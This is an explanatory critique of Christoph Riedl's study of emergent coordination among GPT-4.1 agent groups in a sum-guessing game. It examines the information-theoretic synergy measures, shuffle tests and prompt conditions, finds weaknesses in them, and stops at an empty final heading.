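# Christoph Riedl's study of emergent coordination in groups of language model agents

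## The question and the guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) is a study by Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University. It examines groups of language model agents, which are programs in which a language model receives instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses what to do next. Developers increasingly combine several agents, each with its own prompt and history, into a multi-agent system that works on one task. Some of these systems write software, with one agent programming and another testing. When such a group does well, the agents may be working as a team, or their separate efforts may just happen to add up. Riedl set out to distinguish these two cases by measurement.

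Good results alone do not show whether agents are working as a team or merely working separately. Ten agents that ignore one another can outperform one agent because ten attempts include more lucky ones, or because their errors cancel out when averaged. In a team, the members' contributions also fit together, so observing the whole group can reveal something that no single member's behavior does. Riedl calls this property "emergence."

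The question comes from research on people. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, a single quantity that predicts how well a group will do on further tasks. The way members worked together was the best predictor of this factor, ahead of individual skill and group composition. It was unclear whether language model agents work together in any measurable sense.

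Riedl posted the first version of the study in October 2025 and revised it in February and March 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, published it in 2026. The first version covered GPT-4.1 and one smaller model, and the revised version added three more.

### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

Riedl's measures come from information theory, which counts information in bits. One bit is what you gain by learning the result of a fair coin toss. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For a target S and a source R,

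I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R),

where H(S), the entropy of S, is the uncertainty about the target beforehand, and H(S | R) is the uncertainty that remains once you know R. The result is zero if R is useless for predicting S, and equals H(S) if R settles the matter.

With two sources, the total I(S; R₁, R₂) leaves open which source contributed what. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to divide it up, partial information decomposition (PID). Redundancy is the information about the target that each source carries on its own. Unique information is what only one source carries. Synergy is what the sources give only when taken together. Two fair coins are enough to produce a pure case of each:

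| Coins and target | First coin alone | Second coin alone | Both coins | What the bit is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins always match the target | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundancy |
| First coin matches the target, second is unrelated | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique information |
| Coins are independent, target is their exclusive-or | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergy |

In the redundant case, both coins copy one target, so they always land the same way and looking at the second after the first adds nothing. When the target is instead the exclusive-or of two coins, it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. If the first coin shows heads, the second is still as likely to be heads as tails, so the target is still as likely to be 0 as 1. The second coin alone is no help either, but someone who sees both knows the target for certain.

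Most real cases are mixtures. Each single-source figure is the sum of the redundancy and that source's unique information, and the figure for both sources is the sum of all four parts:

I(S; R₁) = redundancy + unique₁

I(S; R₂) = redundancy + unique₂

I(S; R₁, R₂) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

That makes three equations with four unknowns, so the mutual information figures do not determine the parts without another definition. Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the least information that any source gives about each outcome of the target, averaged over the outcomes. In one of their examples, the target has three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2. The first source shows only whether the value is 2, and the second only whether it is 1. Together they always identify the target, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Their definition counts 0.58 bits of this as redundant, because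 for each outcome the less informative source narrows three possibilities to two. Each source has a third of a bit of unique information, and the remaining third of a bit is synergy.

In Riedl's study, the agents' guesses correspond to the coins, and the group's later behavior corresponds to the target. Riedl interprets redundancy as alignment, meaning that several agents carry the same information about where the group is going, and synergy as a sign that their contributions complement one another. But synergy is a pattern in the data that can occur without any shared aim, since the exclusive-or of two coins also yields a full bit of it. It takes further evidence to show that the pattern helps the group do anything.

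### How a round works

Roberts and Goldstone (2011) introduced the game, which they called Group Binary Search, with human players in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*. They compared it to a potluck dinner, where guests decide separately how much food to bring but the total is what matters.

In Riedl's version, the group wins when its members' guesses add up to a hidden target number. Each round, every agent privately picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and a program compares the sum with the target. If they differ, every agent gets the same message, "too high" or "too low". No agent sees the sum or anyone else's guess, or knows how many others are playing. Before guessing again, each agent receives a list of its own past guesses with the feedback on each.

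Riedl illustrates the difficulty with ten agents and a target of 55. The sum is too low if all ten guess 5 (50) and too high if they all guess 6 (60). Agents that reason alike will alternate between these two guesses.

The standard way to find a number from this kind of feedback is binary search, which means always guessing the middle of the remaining range. Ten agents who do this and round down will guess 25 (sum 250), 12 (sum 120), 5 (sum 50), 8 (sum 80) and 6 (sum 60). After only five rounds, each agent seems to have learned that 5 is too low and 6 is too high, which leaves no whole number to guess. The feedback is about the sum, so an agent that reads it as being about its own guess will find it contradictory.

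The agents cannot win if they all guess the same number. Five 5s and five 6s make 55, as do nine 5s and a 10, or one each of the numbers from 1 to 10. Many combinations work, but nobody can say who should guess high and who should guess low.

A group can also win by chance. If each of the ten agents tossed a fair coin to choose between 5 and 6, the sum would be 55 whenever exactly five of them chose 6. This happens in 252 of 1,024 cases, or about a quarter of rounds. Once their guesses had narrowed to 5 and 6, agents choosing at random would usually win within a few rounds without any coordination. Riedl therefore cannot answer his question from the win rate, and needs evidence from how the guesses change over time.

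### What people do in the same game

Roberts and Goldstone tested 106 students at Indiana University in 18 groups of 2 to 17. The target was between 51 and 100, and each game lasted at most 15 rounds. In half of the games, players were told the size of the error as well as its direction. When they were told only the direction, as in Riedl's study, groups of two or three took 6.78 rounds on average, and groups of ten or more took 11.95. Large groups finished sooner when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted to feedback. In interviews afterwards, many members of large groups said they had stopped changing their guesses once the sum was close, because they assumed someone else would make the last correction.

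In *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2024) drew on this game and two others to explain generally how such a division of labor arises. They suggest that roles emerge when each member works toward the shared goal in a way that complements what that member expects the others to do.

Two of the 2011 results fit that account less well. Roberts and Goldstone simulated players that had no beliefs about the others, started from guesses like the students' and took smaller steps whenever the feedback changed direction. These simulated players solved the direction-only games in 10.29 rounds on average, compared with 10.51 for the students. In every large group, at least one person also reported moving the "wrong" way near the target to offset an overreaction they expected from the others. Roberts and Goldstone concluded from their analysis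 that the groups would have finished faster without this. Evidently, reasoning about other players can slow a group down in this game, and players can do about as well with a simple rule for adjusting their guesses.

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj later had four language models play the game and compared them with the students in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026). The clearest difference was that people were willing to leave a guess unchanged. In games that gave the size of the error, 19 percent of the students in large groups kept the same guess from start to finish, which leaves fewer players who need to coordinate. No model did this in any condition. The models tended to change their guesses nearly every round and to overcorrect.

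The difference in speed was much smaller when the feedback gave direction only. Large groups running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took 12.40 rounds with the simpler of two prompts. Maini and colleagues reported 12.85 rounds for the students, though Roberts and Goldstone had reported 11.95 for the same groups. Models can therefore come close to human speed in Riedl's version of the game while behaving quite differently.

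### Choosing the setting

Before the main experiment, Riedl ran the game 7,150 times with different group sizes and temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of zero, copies of one model given the same prompt nearly always give the same answer. In these runs, the agents had to reply with only a number and could not reason in writing first.

Each added member multiplied the odds of success by 0.92. At that rate, ten more members would cut the odds to about 43 percent of their former level. Each added unit of temperature multiplied the odds by 1.50. The example of 55 would lead one to expect this effect of temperature, because identical agents need something to set them apart, and randomness is one thing that can.

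For the main experiment, Riedl used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in groups of ten at a temperature of 1. He ran 200 groups in each of three conditions that differed only in the prompt, so a reliable difference in behavior between conditions is an effect of the wording.

### The three prompts

In the Plain condition, Riedl tells each agent that it is playing a sum guessing game, that its goal is to help its group reach the mystery number, and that it may guess from 0 to 50. The agent then gets its history and is advised to start with binary search, guessing the midpoint of the current range, and to always base its guess on the group feedback. It may reason in writing before it states a final number. The advised strategy suits a lone player, but if all ten agents follow it exactly, they end up in the deadlock between 5 and 6.

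The Persona condition uses the same text with a character description in front. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 of these descriptions, and each group gets ten different ones. One example is Andrej, a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music and teaches refugee youth to code. These details are irrelevant to guessing numbers, but the descriptions give each agent a different starting text, while the Plain agents all start with the same one.

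The third condition is named after theory of mind (ToM), reasoning about what others think or will do. Its prompt keeps the persona and the advice on binary search. The agent should also think step by step, but "only as a secondary approach", about what the others might guess and how their guesses add to the sum. It should consider what roles they might be playing, such as guessing higher or lower, and adapt its adjustment "to complement the group".

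That last phrase limits what the experiment can show. Riedl wants to know whether complementary roles arise in the group, and the phrase directly asks the agents to take them up. If ToM groups turn out to be more complementary, that may be partly because GPT-4.1 follows instructions. Still, the request does not tell any agent whether to go high or low, and no agent can see what the others chose, so ten agents could all try to complement the group and all move the same way. Asking for roles also does not reliably work. Maini and colleagues instructed agents in groups of two or three to develop consistent roles and adapt to the group's behavior, but found no systematic gain, and most of their models took longer with the instruction.

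The other limit is that the study has no condition in which agents receive the ToM request without personas. Comparing Persona with Plain shows what personas do, and comparing ToM with Persona shows what the request adds for agents that already have them. The data therefore don't show whether the request would work alone, or whether agents need distinct characters before thinking about one another helps.

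Riedl does not claim that a group beats a single agent at this game, and the game would be an unlikely place to find such an advantage. Roberts and Goldstone calculated that one player who could name any number from 51 to 100 would find the target by binary search in 4.64 rounds on average. Their large groups needed more than twice as many rounds, because dividing the sum among several players creates a coordination problem that a single player doesn't have.

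## How the tests look for synergy

### From guesses to bits

A finished game is a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. Riedl first subtracts an equal share of the target from every guess:

deviation = guess − target / N

Riedl converts each guess into a deviation by subtracting an equal share of the target, which is the target divided by the number of agents, N. With ten agents and a target of 55, the equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 5 becomes −0.5 and a guess of 6 becomes +0.5. The deviations in a round add up to the group's error, which is the sum of the guesses minus the target. Riedl uses this error as the macro signal V, a single number that describes the whole group.

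He then cuts each variable into two bins at its median. Xᵢ(t) now records only whether agent i's guess in round t was high or low compared with its other guesses, and V(t) does the same for the error. This erases lasting differences in level between agents. An agent whose guesses range from 2 to 4 spends about half its rounds in the high bin, and so does an agent whose guesses range from 8 to 10. An agent that never changes its guess carries no information, although holding still can be a useful role in this game.

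Finally, Riedl pairs each round with the next one, because the oscillation that traps groups in this game appears between consecutive rounds. A game of 15 rounds gives only 14 such pairs. Two agents' current bins and their joint next bins can combine in 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 ways, so there are fewer observations than possible outcomes. Three bins would give 81 outcomes, so he uses two and keeps three as a check.

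### Four measures

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues worked out the theory behind the first two measures in *Reconciling emergences* (2020). They call a feature of a whole system emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. They proved that such a feature exists exactly when the parts have synergy about their joint future. They call the amount of synergy the system's emergence capacity because it limits how much information any feature can add. "Causal" in their theory means only that one thing helps predict another, and Riedl likewise makes no claim about causes beyond the order in time.

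One example is a row of bits that changes at random at every step, except that its parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) tends to stay the same. The parity of the whole row therefore predicts its own next value, but no single bit, or group that leaves a bit out, helps predict anything.

A full decomposition for ten agents is out of reach, because the number of parts grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources. Riedl therefore computes emergence capacity for two agents at a time. The sources are the agents' current bins, and the target is both of their next bins together:

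I(Xᵢ(t), Xⱼ(t); [Xᵢ(t+1), Xⱼ(t+1)]) = redundancy + uniqueᵢ + uniqueⱼ + synergy

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and the group's score is the median synergy across those pairs. This measure doesn't need a macro signal, but it misses any synergy that requires three or more agents, so every pair would score zero in a ten-bit version of the parity example.

The practical criterion compares the whole group with its members one by one:

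S = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+1))

The first term is how well the error predicts its own next value, and the sum adds up how well each agent predicts that next value. The formula uses only mutual information, so it doesn't require choosing a definition of redundancy. A positive score can reflect synergy among any number of agents, but only if V is the right signal. In the ten-bit example, the score is high if V is the parity and close to zero if V is the sum of the bits cut into two bins.

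Riedl adds two measures for groups of three agents:

I3 = I(Xᵢ(t), Xⱼ(t), Xₖ(t); V(t+1))

G3 = I3 − the most that any two of the three predict about V(t+1)

Riedl takes the median I3 and the median G3 over all 120 triplets. He interprets a high I3 as a sign that agents have organized their behavior around the shared goal, and a positive G3 as a sign that the triplet contains information that no pair does. He divides I3 by the entropy of V to get what he calls Total Stability. With two bins, that entropy is close to 1 bit, so I3 and Total Stability are nearly equal.

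### Agents that move together

When ten agents are in the deadlock between 5 and 6, the error alternates between −5 and +5. The current error predicts the next one perfectly, giving 1 bit of information. Each agent's guess also predicts it perfectly, so the guesses add up to 10 bits. The practical criterion is therefore 1 − 10 = −9 bits. With two bins, the current error can give at most 1 bit, so even modest repetition of information across agents will outweigh any synergy in the group.

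In the same game, I3 is 1 bit, its maximum, although this group will never win. I3 measures how predictable the error is, not how small it is, so a group stuck in a regular pattern can score as high as one that is closing in on the target.

G3 helps distinguish agents that copy one another from agents whose information has to be combined. If three agents are copies of one another and the next error follows them, I3 is 1 bit, but any pair also gives 1 bit, so G3 is 0. If the next error is instead high exactly when an odd number of the three guessed high, no pair gives any information about it, but all three together determine it, so I3 and G3 are both 1 bit. G3 misses synergy between just two agents, because the best pair already contains all of it.

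### Agents that have nothing to do with each other

Emergence capacity has a more serious problem. Suppose two agents ignore each other. Each agent's guess is equally likely to be in its high or low bin, and it will stay in that bin in the next round. Each agent's current bin gives 1 bit of information about its own next bin and none about the other's. Together, the two current bins give 2 bits about the agents' joint future. The natural description is 1 bit of unique information from each agent, with no redundancy or synergy.

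Riedl computes redundancy with the definition by Williams and Beer, known as I_min:

I_min = Σₛ p(s) · min[I(S = s; R₁), I(S = s; R₂)]

For each outcome s, I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' amounts of information about s, then averages the results over all outcomes. In this example there are four equally likely outcomes, and knowing either agent's current bin narrows them to two. Each agent therefore always provides 1 bit, so I_min is 1 bit. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining bit of the total must count as synergy.

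The objection is old. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, showed that I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent bits. They attributed this to I_min comparing how much information the sources provide about the target while ignoring whether it is the same information. They credit Griffith with noticing such problems earlier. The example appears as the "two-bit copy problem" in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013).

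Emergence capacity is prone to this problem because its target is the agents' own next guesses, and any two agents with habits partly copy their current guesses into that target. If two unconnected agents each stay in their current bin nine times out of ten, each agent's guess gives 0.53 bits of information about its own next guess, and I_min converts this into 0.53 bits of synergy between them.

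Not everyone agrees that the right answer is zero. *On extractable shared information* (2017) mentions an argument from game theory that independent variables can share some information about a target, but it also treats a full bit as too much. Harder and colleagues proposed a rule that when the target is a copy of the two sources, redundancy must equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here. But Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that with three or more sources, no measure can satisfy both this rule and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every part non-negative.

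That result is not a problem here, because emergence capacity uses only two sources. Harder and colleagues introduced a two-source measure that satisfies the rule, and *Quantifying unique information* (2013) introduced another, which researchers now call BROJA. Both measures give the two unrelated agents zero synergy.

Riedl's second measure of redundancy does not help. Minimum mutual information (MMI) is the smaller of the two sources' total contributions:

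MMI = min[I(S; R₁), I(S; R₂)]

For the unrelated agents this is min[1, 1] = 1 bit, the same answer as before. Riedl calls MMI the more conservative choice, on the grounds that it tends to overestimate redundancy and so lowers synergy. The equations for the four parts imply the opposite:

synergy = I(S; R₁, R₂) − I(S; R₁) − I(S; R₂) + redundancy

The three mutual information terms don't depend on how redundancy is defined, so a definition that gives one more bit of redundancy also gives one more bit of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes MMI as an upper bound on redundancy. MMI therefore also gives an upper bound on synergy, which makes it the least conservative choice.

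The other measures don't require choosing a redundancy measure, but unrelated agents can still produce positive scores. Suppose three agents each stay in their current bin, and the error is high whenever at least two of them are high. I3 is 1 bit. The best pair gives half a bit, because two agents determine the majority only when they agree, so G3 is 0.5. The practical criterion is 0.43. A group total depends on every agent's contribution, so no part of the group predicts it fully, whether or not the agents have adapted to one another.

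### What the shuffles remove

Riedl compares each raw score with a null distribution, the values that the same measure takes on shuffled copies of the data. He makes 200 copies for the main analyses and 1,000 to confirm the emergence results. Each group's p-value is the share of copies that score at least as high as the real game, and Riedl combines these p-values with Fisher's method. A significant combined result means that at least some groups depart from the null, though these may be a small minority. He also subtracts the median of the null from each group's score and uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the corrected scores tend to be above zero.

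To rule out the case of the two unrelated agents, the shuffle has to break the connection between agents while leaving each agent's own habits intact.

The row shuffle randomly reassigns the ten guesses among the agents in every round. The sum stays the same, but the guesses under one agent's name now come from different agents. This destroys the agents' habits along with any connections between them, so two unrelated agents with steady habits would score well above the shuffled copies. Riedl uses the row shuffle to check whether it matters who made which guess, and it is a reasonable test for that purpose.

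Riedl describes the other shuffle, which rearranges time, in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, it shifts the agents' histories in time to "preserve individual dynamics while disrupting cross-agent alignment". If each agent's history shifts by a different amount, unrelated agents keep their habits and score the same as before. The false synergy would then appear equally in the real and shuffled data, and the test would correctly find no synergy.

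According to the appendix, the shuffle cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders them for all agents at once, which fits the mention of "block-shuffled permutations" in the results section. With blocks of two rounds, the length Riedl gives, about half of the steps between consecutive rounds stay intact, and the other half join rounds that were far apart. For agents that stay put nine times out of ten, shuffling lowers that rate to about seven in ten and reduces the false synergy from 0.53 bits to about 0.12. The real game would score 0.41 bits higher than its shuffled copies even though the agents are independent. A significant emergence capacity against this null may therefore reflect only that agents' guesses depend on their own previous guesses.

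The agents' guesses can be related simply because all the agents react to the same feedback. Shifting each agent's history separately would break this relation too, so a significant result could come from shared feedback without any division of labor.

The block shuffle corrects one of the earlier distortions, which made a perfect deadlock look like successful organization. If ten agents alternate perfectly between 5 and 6, every block of two rounds is the same, so reordering the blocks changes nothing. The shuffled copies have the same I3 (1 bit) and practical criterion (−9 bits) as the original, so both corrected scores are zero.

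### Trends, a simulated player and small samples

Agents may also look predictable because they all start high and move down. To remove this drift, Riedl fits a straight line to each agent's deviations over time and keeps only the residuals. Two unrelated agents that merely drift would then produce little false synergy. But a straight line fits binary search badly, because the search takes large steps at first and small ones later. The correction also doesn't remove habits that have no trend.

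Riedl acknowledges that a line captures only one kind of trend. As an alternative, he simulates groups of agents that follow binary search mechanically and measures how far the real guesses depart from this baseline. The simulated groups win only when the target is divisible by the number of agents. Subtracting the baseline removes the predictability that comes from the advised strategy, including its uneven steps, but not habits that aren't part of binary search, such as one agent's tendency to stay above the midpoint.

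Other corrections deal with the shortage of data. Estimates of mutual information from small samples are too high on average, because chance patterns look like real ones. Jeffreys smoothing adds half an imaginary observation to every possible outcome. With 16 outcomes, that makes 8 imaginary observations, which is a lot for a game with only 14 real ones. The Miller–Madow correction adjusts the entropy estimates for the number of outcomes that occur in the data. Neither correction addresses the false synergy of the unrelated agents, which would remain even with unlimited data.

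The shortage also makes the practical criterion's raw score too low, because the formula subtracts ten overestimated terms and adds only one. Subtracting the null has to compensate for this. The largest corrected score Riedl reports is 4.88 bits. With two bins, the uncorrected score cannot exceed 1 bit, so nearly 4 bits must come from the correction.

### A test without bins

To look for lasting differences between agents, Riedl uses a separate statistical test that works on the deviations themselves. He fits three mixed models to every game, each of which adds something to the one before:

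m₀: deviation = average + effect of the round + noise

m₁: m₀ + a constant level for each agent

m₂: m₁ + a slope over time for each agent

The effect of the round accounts for anything that moves the whole group, such as the shift in guesses after the feedback "too high". If m₁ fits significantly better than m₀, some agents consistently guess higher than others. If m₂ fits better still, agents differ in how their guesses change over the game. Riedl makes both comparisons with likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain.

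This test uses the information that binning discards. It can distinguish an agent that stays around 3 from one that stays around 9, and it shows which kind of difference a group has. However, it gives no evidence of teamwork, because two agents that ignore each other can easily have different levels.

The test also tends to find differences too easily. In the models, noise is independent from round to round, but every agent bases its next guess on its own history. An agent that happens to start low and stays there for a while will therefore look as if it had a lasting role. Riedl also counts a group as differentiated if either comparison gives a p-value below 0.05, which allows two chances for a false alarm.

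### How to interpret the practical criterion

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas included a checklist for claims of synergy in their wider argument about emergence in AI. They recommend first running the whole analysis on simple examples with known answers. In one, which they call UNQ, two sources each supply a different bit, as the two unrelated agents do. They also recommend using a second redundancy measure that is "able to disagree with the first". I_min and MMI give the same wrong answer for the unrelated agents, so their agreement in the 2025 study does little to rule out this error.

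A negative score on the practical criterion is inconclusive, because the formula can subtract the same redundant information as many times as there are agents. The ten agents in lockstep are the extreme case. Riedl and Rosas suggest a corrected version from *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026). It removes the double counting step by step, so it stays sensitive when there are many parts.

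A positive score can also mislead. If the agents' individual terms are all close to zero, the score is roughly the first term, which measures how well the error predicts itself. Riedl and Rosas warn that such a result reflects the macro signal and is no evidence of synergy. In the parity example, the individual terms are also zero, but the emergence is real because the bits fully determine their parity. This meets a condition of the proof by Rosas and colleagues, that the whole adds nothing once the state of every part is known. In the guessing game, the original guesses determine the error, but the binned ones do not. A bin shows that an agent guessed above its median but not whether it was by 1 or by 20, while the error includes the full amount. The error can therefore contain information about its next value that binning removed from the guesses, and the formula counts that information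 as emergence.

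## What the GPT-4.1 groups did under each prompt

The three prompts made no significant difference to how often the groups won. Riedl ran 200 games in each condition. If about half the groups win, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two conditions extends about ten percentage points in each direction, so asking the agents to think about others could have helped or hurt by a few points without producing a significant difference.

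The Decoder's article on the study, *A new information-theory framework reveals when multi-agent AI systems truly work*, credited only the ToM setup with "real teamwork" and did not mention that the ToM groups were no more successful than the others. The differences Riedl found between the prompts were in how the groups played.

### The emergence tests

The table gives p-values from Wilcoxon tests of whether the groups' scores tend to be above zero, after Riedl removed a straight-line trend and subtracted the median of the shuffled copies. The first two measures are his tests of emergence. The last two show how well three agents together predict the group's next error.

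| Measure | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Practical criterion, three bins | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Emergence capacity | highly significant | highly significant | 0.099 |
| Emergence capacity, three bins | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| I3 | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Total Stability | 0.976 | 0.858 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

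On the practical criterion, about 3.5 percent of the 600 groups, or 21, had an individual p-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent, or 30, expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values with Fisher's method, the result was below 10⁻¹⁶ in every condition. The two results are compatible if many groups scored slightly higher than their shuffled copies and hardly any scored much higher. For 200 groups to reach 10⁻¹⁶, the geometric mean of their p-values has to be about 0.18, compared with 0.37 by chance. The evidence therefore supports a small shift across many groups but doesn't identify a set of clearly emergent ones.

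Fisher's method can also let a single game decide the combined result. If a p-value is the share of shuffled copies that score at least as high as the real game, a game that scores higher than all 200 copies gets a p-value of zero, which makes the combined p-value zero. The Wilcoxon tests avoid this because they use the scores directly. They support the same conclusion about size. With the trend removed, the median score across all groups was 0.073 bits, and at least a quarter of the groups scored below zero. When Riedl subtracted the simulated binary-search players instead of a straight line, the median was 0.110 bits.

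The evidence was strongest in the Plain condition and weakest in the ToM condition. This may be partly because agreement lowers a group's score on the practical criterion, so a low score for ToM groups could mean that their members were well aligned.

That explanation doesn't apply to emergence capacity, which carries no such penalty. Tested individually, 37 percent of Plain groups, 44 percent of Persona groups and only 18 percent of ToM groups had a significant score. Under the MMI definition of redundancy, the figures fell to 22, 26 and 12.4 percent, respectively. Riedl writes in the main text that emergence capacity is significantly above its null "across conditions", but the appendix reports p = 0.099 for the ToM groups.

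The lower scores under the ToM prompt don't necessarily mean that it reduced synergy. Emergence capacity can count two unrelated agents' habits as synergy, as in the two-bit copy problem, and the block shuffle removes only part of this error. The ToM agents may have scored lower because each agent's next guess depended less on its own previous one. Likewise, the 44 percent of Persona groups may include many whose agents had steady habits but no connection with one another.

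### Two checks that favor the ToM prompt

In two stricter checks, only the ToM condition passed. One used three bins, with the simulated binary-search players as the baseline (p = 0.025). The other applied the practical criterion to only the first ten rounds, so that long games did not count for more than short ones (p = 0.028).

Neither result is robust. With three bins and a straight-line trend removed, the ToM groups had a p-value of 0.991 for emergence capacity, while both other conditions passed easily. These tests are one-sided, so a value that close to 1 means the ToM groups' scores tended to fall below those of the shuffled copies. A test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.009. Whether ToM groups have more or less synergy than the null therefore depends on which baseline Riedl subtracts.

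The result of the other check depends on how many rounds are kept. When Riedl kept 15 rounds instead of ten, the ToM groups still passed (p = 0.0004), the Plain groups now passed too (p = 0.001), and the Persona groups came close (p = 0.059). Ten rounds give only nine steps from one round to the next, so Plain and Persona may have failed for lack of data. A pass could also be due to chance. Even with no real effect, three independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 14 percent chance of producing at least one pass, and Riedl ran many more than three.

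In the paper's main results, the ToM condition had the weakest evidence of the three conditions on both emergence criteria, and its emergence capacity was not significantly above zero. These results do not support Riedl's description on the project page of both criteria as "significantly elevated in the ToM condition".

### Predictable groups

The ToM prompt had a much clearer effect on I3, the information that three agents jointly carry about the next error. ToM groups scored well above their shuffled copies, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. Plain and Persona groups did not, and the Plain p-value of 0.974 suggests that Plain groups scored slightly below their copies. Substantially more groups also had a significantly positive I3 under ToM.

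Borrowing terms from physics, Riedl says that Plain and Persona groups remain in a "gaseous" state, while the ToM prompt steers groups into a "deep basin of attraction", a state that a system settles into and returns to after a disturbance. His measure of this, Total Stability, is nearly identical to I3, so it adds no independent evidence. He also did not disturb any group to test whether it would return.

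The score shows that the agents' guesses helped predict the next error better in the real game than in the block-shuffled copies. This rules out the simplest deadlock, which would score zero, but the group could still have settled into some other regular pattern away from the target. If greater predictability usually meant that a group was closing in on the answer, ToM groups would probably have won more often, but their win rate was not measurably higher.

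### Differences between agents

Using mixed models, Riedl also found that agents in many groups differed from one another, substantially more in the Persona condition than in Plain, and still more under ToM. He attributes the differences in Plain groups to random variation and drift in the model's answers. In his account, personas give agents stable preferences, and thinking about the other agents turns these small differences into self-reinforcing roles.

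Different speeds of adjustment could produce much of the same pattern. In about 32 percent of groups, the agents' guesses had significantly different slopes over time. Riedl argues that this doesn't explain everything, because the mixed models also show constant differences in level and the synergy results remain after he removes trends. The mixed models tend to misclassify slow drift as a role, but that would affect all three conditions, so the comparison between conditions is more convincing than the count in any one of them. The error could still exaggerate the ToM effect if the ToM prompt made agents stay near their previous guesses for longer.

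The agents' written reasoning shows that they responded to the request. Riedl quotes four members of one ToM group in the third round, after all four had received the same feedback. One expected some agents to guess 4 or 5 and others 7 or 8, so it chose 6. Another rounded down to 8 because "sometimes others might guess the midpoint up". A third also chose 8, so that if someone picked 9 or 10, its guess would "help cover the lower part safely". The fourth kept to the midpoint and hoped clever teammates would guess on either side of it, to "box in this mystery number".

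Only the sum of the guesses counts in this game, so having somebody on each side of the answer does not help. The last two explanations would make sense in a game where one correct guess wins. Two of the agents also chose the same number for different reasons. The agents refer to other players in their reasoning, but this does not amount to a plan for dividing up the total. Maini and colleagues likewise found that models often wrote about other players' strategies when prompted to reason before guessing, but this did little to reduce their constant switching.

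The personas also appear in the agents' writing. One agent began, "In my experience (whether it's corraling cattle or wrangling numbers)", and then recommended starting near the middle. Every agent's prompt included that advice, so in this case the persona affected the explanation and not the choice.

### Does it matter who the agents are?

Each group drew ten personas from the same set of 20, so Riedl could test whether the presence of any persona predicted the group's success, the number of rounds it took to win, its synergy or its redundancy. None of the four tests was significant, with p-values from 0.144 to 0.910.

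He then had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rate how similar each pair of personas was in personality and background, on a scale from 0 to 10, and used the ratings to calculate how diverse each group was. Diversity did not predict any of the four outcomes either (the lowest p-value was 0.113). Riedl concludes that having personas matters because they give agents something to differentiate around, regardless of who the personas are.

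The diversity test covered a narrow range. Any two groups shared five personas on average, and the diversity scores had a mean of 5.46 and a standard deviation of only 0.39, so the test never compared groups of nearly identical personas with groups whose personas had nothing in common. Riedl's four outcomes also leave out differentiation, where personas had their clearest effect. Some characters may well guess consistently higher than others without changing the group's chance of winning. Any text that differs between agents might also work as well as a persona, since no condition used differing text without a character in it.

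### Complementary or redundant?

G3 measures the information that a triplet of agents carries beyond its best pair, so it could reveal a division of labor among three agents. In the 2025 version of the study, Riedl reported a G3 above zero in all three conditions. After he corrected it for bias in the 2026 revision, G3 was near zero in Persona and ToM and stayed slightly positive only in the Plain groups (p = 0.026). He attributes that remaining value to temporary correlations and oscillation because the Plain groups showed no stability.

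This change came with a different explanation of what the ToM prompt does. In the revised text, Riedl attributes the groups' stability to "pairwise alignment rather than irreducible triplet complexity" and calls the resulting state "robust but informationally redundant". He compares it to mean-field models in physics, in which each particle responds to the average of all the others. The comparison fits because agents in this game can react only to the sum.

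In the abstract, however, Riedl writes that ToM groups show "goal-directed complementarity across agents". In the later paper, Riedl and Rosas offer a way to combine the two descriptions, in which alignment between pairs supplies the redundancy and lasting differences between agents supply the synergy.

Agents can be redundant in one respect while differing in another. Suppose one agent guesses between 2 and 4 and another between 8 and 10. If both go up after "too low" and down after "too high", they are always in the same bin and carry the same information about the next error, so they are fully redundant. They still contribute different amounts to the sum, and those amounts might complement each other.

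But this kind of complementarity is not synergy in the information-theoretic sense. The synergy measures do not detect it, because binning removes differences in level, and the mixed models cannot show whether the levels fit together. A direct test would check whether some agents' high guesses offset others' low ones, for instance by comparing a real group's errors with those of artificial groups assembled from agents in separate games with the same target.

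A G3 of zero still allows synergy between two agents. Emergence capacity is the only measure aimed at pairs, and the ToM groups had the lowest share of significant scores on it. Riedl and Rosas nevertheless write, in a conjecture about theory of mind at several levels of AI systems, that ToM prompting shifts groups toward "synergy dominance". For GPT-4.1, the results better support saying that ToM groups were more predictable, that their agents were more distinct, and that the agents carried overlapping information about the next error.

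### Did synergy help groups win?

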